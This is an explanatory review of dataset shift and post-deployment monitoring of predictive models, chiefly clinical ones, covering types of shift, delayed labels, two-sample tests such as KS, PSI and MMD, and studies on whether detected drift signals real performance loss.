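# Detecting dataset shift and monitoring deployed models: does it give early warning of failure?

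## What can change after a model is deployed, and what counts as early warning?

A predictive model is a formula or program that uses facts about a case to predict something not yet known, such as whether a patient has sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a card payment is fraudulent, or a borrower will default. Its builders fit it to past cases with known outcomes, then validate it by comparing its predictions for other past cases with what happened. If the predictions are accurate enough, a hospital or bank deploys the model on live cases. Monitoring means continuing to check the model after it is deployed.

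Deploying a model relies on the inference that it will predict well now because it predicted well in validation. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) points out that the usual forms of validation (on held-back cases from the same source, on a later period, or at another institution) each estimate performance under conditions similar to those of the evaluation data. Those conditions rarely persist in clinical practice. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), a philosophy paper, argues that if someone believes a model's output, the probability that their belief is correct equals the model's accuracy "over the relevant set of situations". Last year's situations may no longer be the relevant ones.

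Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in the data a model was built on and that in the data it now receives. For example, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis-alert model in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the hospital's patient population and the link between fever and bacterial sepsis.

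### One ward, one model

To illustrate the definitions, this section uses an invented hospital ward that sees 1,000 patients a month, 300 of them with a fever. Sepsis occurs in 60% of the patients with a fever and 10% of the other 700, so 250 patients have it. These rates were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Real rates are far lower, about 7% for one sepsis model that Kopanitsa followed. The ward's model uses only fever to predict risk, giving 60% for patients with a fever and 10% for the rest, and it sends an alert whenever the predicted risk exceeds 50%.

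Accuracy is the share of correct calls. The ward gets 180 correct alerts and 630 patients correctly left alone, so accuracy is 81%.

Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases, usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. A useless ranking gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. On this ward, 72% of septic patients have a fever, compared with 16% of the rest, and the AUROC is 0.78.

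A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, a model that predicts sepsis is perfectly calibrated if 60% of the patients given a 60% forecast have sepsis, 10% of those given a 10% forecast have it, and the same is true of every other forecast it makes.

A model's calibration can get worse while its ranking of patients stays the same. If someone halved every forecast from a well-calibrated model, the probabilities would be too low, but the order of the patients and the AUROC would not change.

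### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and one can split it in two equivalent ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

The vertical bar means "given". Of the 300 patients with a fever, 60% have sepsis, and of the 250 with sepsis, 72% have a fever. Both calculations give 180 patients with both conditions. The types of shift differ in which of these quantities changes and which stays the same.

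In covariate shift the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of an urban hospital that acquires rural primary care practices and so gets a different mix of patients. Suppose the invented ward starts to receive twice as many patients with a fever:

| | Patients before | Patients now | Forecast | Sepsis rate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
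| No fever | 700 | 400 | 10% | 10% |
| Fever | 300 | 600 | 60% | 60% |

Calibration is still perfect, and nothing the model has learned is out of date. But accuracy falls from 81% to 72%, and the AUROC falls to 0.75, because more patients now belong to the group whose outcome is hard to predict.

In label shift the frequency of outcomes, P(Y), changes while the inputs typical of each outcome, P(X|Y), stay the same. Seasonal influenza is the example in Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. Suppose sepsis on the ward drops from 250 cases to 100, and septic patients run fevers as often as before:

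| | Patients before | Patients now | Forecast | Sepsis rate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fever | 700 | 784 | 10% | 3.6% |
| Fever | 300 | 216 | 60% | 33% |

The AUROC does not change, but the model is no longer well calibrated. Its forecasts add up to 208 expected cases, about twice the real number. Accuracy rises to 83%, so a team that watched only accuracy would think things had improved.

In concept shift the relation of outcomes to inputs, P(Y|X), changes. Finlayson and colleagues mention the arrival of high-sensitivity tests for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, after which a "detectable" level no longer meant what it used to. On the ward, suppose some new illness makes fever worthless as a sign of sepsis:

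| | Patients before | Patients now | Forecast | Sepsis rate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fever | 700 | 700 | 10% | 25% |
| Fever | 300 | 300 | 60% | 25% |

Accuracy drops to 60% and the AUROC to 0.5, which is no better than chance. The ward still has the same number of fevers, the same forecasts, the same 300 alerts and the same 250 cases of sepsis as before, so you can only detect the failure by matching individual forecasts with individual outcomes.

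The first two tables follow a general rule, which van Amsterdam (2024) proves in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. A perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated when only P(X) shifts, provided the new patients include no kinds absent from the training data, and a model's AUROC stays the same when only P(Y) shifts. This is because calibration depends on outcomes given inputs, while discrimination depends on inputs given outcomes. Which shift to expect depends on whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs. A prognosis predicts a later effect from its causes, such as age and cholesterol, so a new mix of patients usually changes P(X). A diagnosis infers a disease from the symptoms it causes, so a new mix usually changes P(Y).

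Van Amsterdam checked this against 1,170 published re-validations of 342 cardiovascular models, and the AUROC did vary about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since only 16 of the re-validations were of diagnostic models and the data included no calibration figures. Still, it seems right that a lower AUROC for a prognostic model may mean only that its patients have changed.

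Real shifts don't always fit one of these types. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics find pure covariate shift and pure label shift insufficient for common tasks, and works with a type that combines them. The types also overlap in theory. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out that label shift also changes P(Y|X), as the ward's sepsis rates show, so identifying it requires checking whether P(X|Y) is unchanged.

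New inputs also cannot show which type of shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift. On the ward, a fall in fevers from 300 to 216 is consistent with either. If the risk of sepsis within each group has stayed the same (covariate shift), there are 208 septic patients. If sepsis itself has become rarer (label shift), there are 100.

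Terms vary between papers. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "global drift". "Concept drift" is more confusing because it has conflicting meanings. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) uses it for any change in the distribution and calls a change in P(Y|X) "real drift", while Dolin and colleagues use "concept drift" only for a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed. Hinder and colleagues also sort changes by pace. A change may be abrupt or incremental, may mix old and new cases for a while, or may recur seasonally. Pace matters for early warning because a small weekly slide is much harder to tell from noise than a jump.

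### The four kinds of signal

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, lists eleven kinds of evidence that a monitor can use, several of them specific to language models. For a predictive model, four kinds cover most of what a monitor needs to measure.

| Signal | On the sepsis ward | When it becomes available |
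|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of patients with a fever | At the moment of prediction |
| Predictions | Average forecast, number of alerts | At the moment of prediction |
| Operational signals | Empty temperature fields, late laboratory results | At the moment of prediction |
| Outcomes | Confirmed cases of sepsis | After a delay, or never |

Inputs and predictions mean little by themselves, so a monitor compares them with reference data, which is earlier data treated as normal. Naveed and colleagues stress that a change in predictions does not by itself establish that performance has fallen. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) rates how observable each kind of shift is without outcomes: covariate shift is observable, label shift is partly observable, and concept shift is not observable. The ward's third table is a case of concept shift.

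Operational signals describe the systems that supply the model's inputs. They can sometimes point to a cause when no input statistic changes, which is why Finlayson and colleagues want routine IT protocols to flag every institution-wide change upstream of a model.

Outcomes are the only direct evidence of whether a model's predictions were right. The true outcome for a prediction is its label, and label delay is the time between the prediction and the label's arrival. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calls this delay "verification latency" and gives examples: fraud is confirmed after a dispute, a diagnosis after laboratory results, and a loan default months after the decision. Kopanitsa recorded the typical delays for four models in one large healthcare organisation. They were 24 to 72 hours for transfers to intensive care, 3 to 14 days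 for sepsis, 7 to 30 days for bad outcomes after a scan, and 2 to 8 weeks for confirmed diagnoses in specialty clinics.

Solozobov calls the wait for labels a "blind period". On the ward where fever no longer helps predict sepsis, 105 more septic patients a month go without an alert than before. If labels take two weeks to arrive, about 50 of these patients are missed before the first label from the new regime comes in, and a single label is not enough to show that the model has got worse.

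*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested the effect of delayed labels on a simulated mental-health model, with an alarm set to fire when precision (the share of flagged cases that really have the outcome) fell more than 5% below its baseline. With instant labels, the alarm fired shortly after the decline began. With a one-week delay it fired several steps late, and with a one-month delay it never fired in the 20 steps of the simulation. A month was 18 of those steps, so the set-up nearly guaranteed that last result. Still, the same problem can arise in practice when labels take longer to arrive than the model takes to fail.

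Early labels can also be misleading. If a model predicts whether patients will have a bad outcome within 30 days, a patient who has one on day 8 is labeled that day, but a patient who stays well is not labeled until day 30. A team that scores the model on the labels received so far will therefore overestimate the rate of bad outcomes. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* states that such a score is biased unless the timing of the labels is unrelated to both the outcome and the model's decision, in which case it is only late.

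### When a monitor would have caught a failure in time

Dolin and colleagues separate two questions that monitoring tends to run together. One asks whether the data have changed at all, so the hypothesis under test is that the old and new distributions are equal. The other asks whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerable amount τ, so the hypothesis is

M(before) − M(now) ≤ τ

where M is a stated measure such as accuracy, and the users choose τ by what would matter in the clinic. A shift that worsens the stated measure is a harmful shift. Plenty of detectable shifts are harmless, and *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) accordingly wants warnings kept for changes that significantly degrade performance.

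Even a correct alarm about a harmful shift may be no use to anybody. Evidence from the field is also scarce: of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, only nine evaluate it in live production. Documented failures offer another way to judge, if one asks what a monitor would have done at the time. A monitor would have caught a failure in time if four things hold:

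1. The signal existed: someone was recording, at the time, a quantity that the failure moved.
2. A rule fixed beforehand would have fired before people noticed the failure or before harm built up.
3. The alarm would have stood out from the monitor's routine alarms.
4. Someone could have acted on it.

The words "fixed beforehand" matter because anyone who knows the date of a failure can find a statistic and threshold that would have flagged it, even if nobody would have known to choose them in advance. Lead time is the gap between the alarm and the moment when people noticed the failure, or when harm had built up. Comparing the alarm against people is a fair test because staff are often the monitor already in place, but it isn't always a hard test. Dolin and colleagues warn that significant harm may already have occurred by the time clinicians detect a decline.

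Whether an alert stands out depends on how often the monitor normally fires. A monitor that fires every week will also fire in the week of a failure, but by then staff may have stopped reading its alerts. Naveed and colleagues found that 15 of their sources reported problems with badly set thresholds and the alert fatigue that results.

To act on an alarm, a person needs the authority to pause or repair the model and enough information to decide. The most common difficulty in the same review is finding which component caused the problem (31 sources), followed by unclear responsibilities and missing skills (30). Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) write in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that any health system using AI in care is responsible for being able to assess and disable alerts rapidly. Yet Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare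 tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

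## How do tests for changed inputs and predictions work?

Inputs and predictions are available as soon as a model runs, so they are a natural place to start monitoring. A sample of recent data will never match the reference data exactly, so a two-sample test checks whether the two differ by more than chance would explain.

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the routine that all these tests share. The user picks a significance level α, usually 0.05, and computes a statistic, a number that tends to be larger the more the two samples differ. The user then computes the p-value, which is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. If the p-value is below α, the user concludes that the distribution has changed. With α at 0.05, the test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time when the distribution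 has not changed. A test's power is its chance of raising an alarm when there is a change, and it depends on the size of the change and the number of cases.

### One feature at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test suits a numerical feature such as body temperature. For every value z, take the share of each sample at or below z. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

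Suppose 70% of the ward's patients used to have a temperature below 38 °C, 62% do now, and the gap is no larger at any other temperature. Then D is 0.08. For samples of n and m patients, D is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)). This threshold is 0.061 with 1,000 patients in each sample, so the change is significant, but with 200 in each it is 0.136, so the same change is not significant.

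The KS test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Dolin and colleagues recommend it for moderate sample sizes and suggest the related Anderson–Darling test where rare, extreme values matter most. For a feature with categories, such as fever or no fever, the usual choice is a chi-squared test, which compares the count in each category with the count expected if nothing had changed.

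Most models have many features, and testing each one makes false alarms more likely. If a team tests 40 independent features at the 5% level, it has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, so each of the 40 tests raises an alarm only if p < 0.00125. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or below, but a change in any one feature has to be larger before the test detects it.

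Banks have long used a different measure, the population stability index (PSI), to check whether today's loan applicants resemble the ones behind a credit scorecard. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* gives the usual recipe. Sort the reference values into about ten bins that each hold roughly 10% of the cases, find the share of new cases in each bin, and add up over the bins:

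PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

By convention, a PSI under 0.10 means little change, and one above 0.25 means action is needed. On the invented ward, with two bins, the covariate shift that doubled the share of patients with a fever from 30% to 60% gives a PSI of 0.38. The label shift, which cut the share to 21.6%, gives a PSI of 0.04, which counts as "little change" even though the model was by then predicting twice as many cases of sepsis as occurred.

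A chi-squared test on the same patients, 1,000 before and 1,000 after, gives p < 0.0001. The two results are compatible because PSI measures the size of a change, while a p-value measures how likely a change at least that large would be by chance alone. But the conventional cut-offs for PSI are the same for every sample size. When nothing has changed, PSI calculated with ten bins averages about 0.18 with 100 cases in each sample and about 0.002 with 10,000.

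### Many features at once

Sometimes every feature keeps its old distribution and only the combinations change. Suppose fever and a fast heart rate used to occur in the same patients and now occur in different ones. If the number of patients with each symptom stays the same, a test on either feature alone finds nothing. Hinder and colleagues note that people can hardly ever spot such a change without help from a machine.

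Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases instead. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference in average value that any function f from a chosen family can produce between the two distributions:

MMD = max over f of (average of f over old cases − average of f over new cases)

The family has to consist of fairly smooth functions. With no limit on f, some function would separate any two samples, even two from the same source. For the right family the search for f reduces to averaging a kernel k, which is a score for how similar two cases are:

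MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

A common kernel is k = exp(−distance²/σ), which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. Take two old patients with temperatures of 36.8 and 37.0 °C, two new ones with 38.8 and 39.0 °C, and σ = 1. Similarity within each pair is 0.96 and average similarity across the pairs is 0.02, so MMD² is about 1.88. If the new patients also had temperatures of 36.8 and 37.0 °C, it would be about −0.04. (The true value can't be negative, but this estimate can.)

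The kernel determines which changes the test can detect. Gretton and colleagues show that with the kernel above, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, MMD is also zero for distributions that have the same mean and variance but different tails.

To decide whether an MMD² is large, one can use a permutation test:

1. Compute MMD² for the real samples.
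2. Pool all the cases, shuffle them, and deal them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute MMD² for the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD² at least as large as the real one.

If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and the real split should look like any other. Four patients are too few to detect a change, because they can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so the p-value can't go below one third.

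Permutation tests that compare pairs of cases take a lot of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size and every shuffle needs a new calculation. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express, 2025) splits the data into batches instead. It measures the distance from a batch of training data to each batch of reference data and each batch of new data, then uses a t-test to check whether the new batches are, on average, farther away or closer than the reference batches. For 5,000 cases in 50 batches of 100, this takes about 50,000 times less computation than a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles. In the paper's simulations, it also had more statistical power than the unbatched test for the same amount of computation.

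The classifier two-sample test replaces the kernel with a second model. Lopez-Paz and Oquab label old cases 0 and new cases 1, shuffle them, train a classifier on one part to predict the label, and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the distribution hasn't changed, the classifier can only guess, and the number of correct answers on n held-out cases follows a binomial distribution with probability ½. Accuracy clearly above 50% means that something has changed. Hinder and colleagues show that a distribution has shifted exactly when the data and their time of arrival are statistically dependent. A classifier that can tell old cases from new ones by their inputs has detected such a dependence.

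Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for the power:

power ≈ Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²))

Here ε is the classifier's true accuracy minus ½, z is 1.645 for α = 0.05, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When fevers on the ward fall from 30% to 21.6%, the best possible rule guesses "old" for patients with a fever and "new" for everyone else, and is right 54.2% of the time. With half the patients held out, the power is about 84% for 2,000 patients and about 32% for 400.

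A chi-squared test on all 2,000 patients would have a power of 99%. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives two reasons why classifier tests lose power: cases used to train the classifier can't also be used in the test, and accuracy is a coarse statistic. However, classifier tests don't require anyone to decide in advance what to compare, and a person can see what has changed by looking at the cases that the classifier most confidently identifies as old or new.

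### Testing the model's own outputs

The deployed model already reduces each case to one or a few numbers, and a team can test those. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia model for chest X-rays, trained in August, that flags 0.1% of patients in the following months and 5% in January. The model is fixed, so its inputs must have changed. Black-box shift detection checks for such changes by comparing the model's earlier and current outputs with a KS test or any other two-sample test.

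A change in a model's outputs implies a change in its inputs, but the inputs can change without affecting the outputs. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under label shift, the distribution of predicted classes changes if and only if the frequency of outcomes does. This requires that every outcome in the new data also occurs in the reference data, and that the model can tell the outcomes apart to some degree. When they removed half the images of one digit from part of a set of handwritten digits, testing the outputs had more power than a kernel test on the images, and its power grew as they trained the model for longer.

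Under label shift the outputs also reveal the new frequency of outcomes. A model's sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags. Both depend only on what the two groups' inputs look like, which label shift leaves unchanged. So if a model's error rates are known from reference data, the equation below has one unknown:

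flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If a model has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 for a condition that 10% of patients have, it flags (0.1 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 17% of patients. If the flagged share rises to 24% one month and only prevalence has changed, the new prevalence is (0.24 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 20%.

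Sampling error makes this estimate uncertain. With 1,000 patients, the flagged share has a standard error of 1.35 percentage points. Dividing by 0.7 raises that to 1.9 points, so the estimate is 20%, give or take about 4 points. If the sensitivity were only 0.3, the divisor would be 0.2 and the same error would grow to nearly 7 points. If sensitivity equalled the false-positive rate, the divisor would be zero and the method would fail. For models with more than two classes, Lipton and colleagues invert a table of predicted against true classes instead of dividing, and their error bound also grows as the model gets worse at telling classes apart.

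The larger uncertainty is whether only prevalence has changed. Here are three explanations for the same 240 flags per 1,000 patients:

| | Before | Condition more common (label shift) | More high-risk patients (covariate shift) | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 200 | 131 | 100 |
| Flagged patients | 170 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 160 | 113 | 80 |
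| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 67% | 47% | 33% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 86% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% | 15% | 18% |

Under label shift, a flag is more likely to be correct than before. Under covariate shift, where the risk among flagged patients and among unflagged patients stays the same, it is as likely to be correct as before. In the last column, prevalence and sensitivity are unchanged but the false-positive rate has risen to about 0.18, perhaps because some harmless illness has similar symptoms. Two flags in three are then wrong. A chi-squared test comparing 1,000 patients before the change with 1,000 after would give p ≈ 0.0001 in all three cases.

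A wrong guess about the cause can make a model worse, because label-shift estimates are also used to correct models. Lipton and colleagues retrain the model after weighting each reference case by its outcome's new frequency divided by the old one. In the example, patients with the condition get a weight of 2 and the rest get 0.89. If the real cause was more false alarms, a flagged patient's true risk would be 33%, but the retrained model would put it at 67% and the original model at 47%.

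The flagged share alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the inputs might help. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the reference data to the estimated prevalence and checking whether its inputs then match the new inputs. If label shift is the only change, any remaining difference should be no larger than sampling error. This check can show that the label shift assumption is wrong, but a match doesn't prove the assumption.

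### Which test needs the fewest cases?

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the founding comparison of tests for dataset shift. It used two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects and animals). The test images were altered by adding noise, rotating and shifting them, making adversarial changes designed to fool a model, or removing some of the images in one class. The changes varied in strength and affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images.

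An image has hundreds or thousands of pixel values, so most of their methods first reduce it to a few numbers. They tried eight options, including raw pixels, principal components, random projections, autoencoders (neural networks that compress an image) and the outputs of an image classifier. To these they applied KS tests with a Bonferroni correction, MMD, or a simpler test where the representation called for one. The table gives the share of shifts that some of the combinations detected at α = 0.05, by number of new images:

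| What was compared | Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's class probabilities | KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's predicted class only | Chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Untrained autoencoder's features | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Raw pixels | KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Old-or-new classifier | Binomial | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

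KS tests on the classifier's probabilities did best overall, even for shifts that weren't label shifts. Any deployed classifier that outputs probabilities can therefore also be used to detect shift. Testing only the predicted class lost much of the power, which suggests that a hospital should monitor risk scores as well as the number of alerts. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that many separate KS tests did about as well as MMD, despite the heavy correction for multiple testing.

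The size of the shift mattered more than the choice of test. The best method needed 20 images to detect large shifts more than half the time, 500 for medium shifts and 10,000 for small ones. The averages in the table depend on which shifts the researchers chose to simulate, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

The old-or-new classifier did help explain a shift. MNIST's own training and test sets, supposedly a random split, came out as different. The images the classifier rated most typical of the test set were often sixes, and inspection showed that the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. A KS test on the sixes confirmed the difference (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), though it was harmless.

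In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) ran three of these tests on 130,486 retinal images from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease. They simulated shifts towards particular groups of patients or poorer images. The old-or-new classifier did best, although it had been weak in the earlier study. With 500 images each from the old and new data for training, and 500 for testing, it detected every shift in image quality and every shift towards patients with other eye conditions. It was also the only method to detect a change in the proportion of male and female patients, whose sex people can't tell from a retinal image. It needed 30,000 training images to detect this change 79% of the time.

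Differences in sample size help reconcile the two studies. Rabanser and colleagues' classifier did badly mainly with 100 images or fewer, half of which went into training, and caught up when it had more. Koch and colleagues gave their classifier far more data. They also found that the classifier had to be a powerful network. With 500 test images, a large network detected 100% of shifts in image quality, while a shallow one detected 18%.

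Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, report that the best test depends on the kind of shift. They used chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images. They left out old-or-new classifiers because each new batch of data would need a new one trained. Testing the model's outputs worked best for changes in disease frequency, but it detected under 5% of changes in the sex ratio of chest X-ray patients and only 25% of scanner changes in batches of 250 mammogram exams. MMD on image features detected at least 80% of those scanner changes with nearly every set of features they tried, but it missed more than half of the changes in disease frequency.

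Tests that used features from the diagnostic model itself often missed subtle changes, presumably because the model had learned to ignore whatever didn't bear on the diagnosis. Tests that used features from networks trained without labels did much better, even when the training images were ordinary photographs. Running both kinds of test together, with a Bonferroni correction, detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time with 1,000 images. This combination looks like the safest choice for a team that doesn't know what will go wrong.

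### Telling one kind of shift from another

Roschewitz and colleagues then use the difference between the two tests to identify the shift. Once either test has raised an alarm, their method goes through these steps:

1. Estimate the new disease frequency from the model's outputs, assuming label shift. They use a more recent relative of Lipton and colleagues' method.
2. Resample the reference images to match that frequency.
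3. Compare image features again. If the difference has gone, call it a prevalence shift (another name for label shift).
4. If the difference remains, the images themselves have changed. Compare the model's outputs before and after the resampling. If they differed before and match now, call it a mixed shift. Otherwise call it a covariate shift.

The tests used real images, resampled to create known shifts. With 1,000 images, the method correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts. With about 500 images, it identified 89% of scanner changes.

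These are good results, but the method can only choose from a fixed set of answers, which doesn't include concept shift. It could also choose the wrong answer. Suppose the 24% flag rate in the earlier example came from a new scanner that made healthy tissue look suspicious. The method would estimate a prevalence of 20% and resample the reference images to match. It would still correctly find that the features differ. But the resampled images would also have a 24% flag rate, so comparing flags alone would lead to a verdict of "mixed shift", which wrongly includes a rise in disease. The full range of scores may still differ enough to prevent this error, and the method's accuracy on scanner changes suggests that it usually did.

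The method's developers acknowledge that it also can't separate a change in the patients from a change in the equipment. The same problem arises outside imaging when a data pipeline breaks. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening drops, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or the step that matches users to their listening records may have failed and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case subscribers are no more likely to leave than before. The recorded inputs can look the same in both cases.

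Existing methods for estimating performance without labels assume either that the population has changed or that the data are faulty. Importance weighting, which suits a changed population, gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the new ones. Optimal transport, which suits a data fault, pairs new cases with old ones and carries over the old outcomes. Leest and colleagues used both to estimate the model's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity) on the music data. When behaviour had changed, importance weighting was off by 0.01 and optimal transport by 0.41. When the matching had failed, importance weighting was off by 0.16 and optimal transport by 0.05.

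Their own method gets the missing information from records about the pipeline, such as whether each match succeeded, how old a stored figure is and which version of the code produced it. It recreates the recorded faults in labelled reference data, then reweights those data to resemble the current population, using only features that the faults haven't affected. Running the model on these adjusted data gives an estimate of its current performance. Undoing one fault and rerunning the model shows how much repairing that fault would help.

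In tests on 15 datasets with simulated faults, this was usually more accurate than correcting for either cause alone. When values were missing, the average error in the estimated F1 score across 12 of the datasets was 0.026, compared with 0.040 for importance weighting and 0.048 for assuming no change. Exceptions included loan defaults with missing values, where assuming no change gave the best F1 estimate. The main experiments assume that engineers have correctly identified every fault, which is optimistic for a real incident.

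A simulated 12-week run on the music data tested the method with outcomes that took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, user profiles were failing to match for a substantial share of customers, but fixing this would have gained little. A faulty payment table was doing more harm, and the method correctly ranked it first. In week 8, the model's performance dropped sharply, but the method's estimate didn't reflect it. The share of customers leaving had nearly doubled in a week, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish, and the drop occurred even without the faults they had added.

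## Does a detected change in the data mean the model has got worse?

Two-sample tests measure how much the data have changed, and the amount of change says little about its effect on a model. Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients under 65 and 70% of older ones, and a hospital's age mix changes in one of three ways:

| | Under 40 | 40 to 64 | 65 and over | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 30% | 30% | 84% |
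| Middle-aged patients replace young ones | 20% | 50% | 30% | 84% |
| Old patients replace middle-aged ones | 40% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Middle-aged patients replace old ones | 40% | 50% | 10% | 88% |

Each change moves a fifth of the patients to another age group, so a KS test on age gives the same statistic, D = 0.20, every time (as long as the ages within each group keep the same spread). Yet accuracy can stay the same, fall by 4 points or rise by 4 points, and determining which requires knowing where the model makes its mistakes. More generally, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) prove in *When to Trust a PFN* that a shift in inputs changes accuracy only through the cases it moves into or out of the region where the model is wrong. A monitor that compares inputs responds to movement anywhere.

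The same thing happens with real data. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a tumour-detection model on microscope images from two hospitals that used different scanners from the three reference hospitals. Measured by MMD, both hospitals' images were about 25 times as far from the reference data as random batches of reference images. The model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital but rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the second, even though another distance measure put the second hospital's images twice as far from the reference data as the first's.

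Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, therefore separate three properties of a shift. A shift is detectable if a test can tell the new data from the reference data, task-relevant if it changes something the model uses to make predictions, and harmful if it worsens a stated measure of performance. A shift can be harmful without being detectable in the inputs or outputs, as when fever stopped predicting sepsis on the invented ward.

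### An alarm while performance holds steady

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural test of drift detection. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays, taken between 2016 and 2020 in a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, and a model that detected 14 findings, such as pneumonia. From March 2020, radiologists could plainly see that a previously uncommon pattern of lung damage had become frequent and that fewer patients were coming in with other diseases.

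The monitor used MMD to compare 500 recent images with 500 earlier ones, representing each image by the model's outputs and by features from an autoencoder. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay, partly because each sample covered at least 30 days of images. Over the same period, the model's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, barely changed.

Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking a model's performance is a poor way to detect changes in the data. But a hospital mostly wants to know about performance, and by that standard the monitor flagged a change that did no measured harm.

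The average AUROC covers 14 findings, so it can hide a fall in one of them. When the researchers simulated a different mix of hospital sites, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for single findings changed more. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so failing to recognise it did not lower the model's score. The labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and that software may have become less accurate as the reports changed. These are reasons to doubt that the AUROC fully captures the model's performance, but none of them is evidence of harm. The alarm correctly detected a change in the patients, but it did not show whether the model had got worse.

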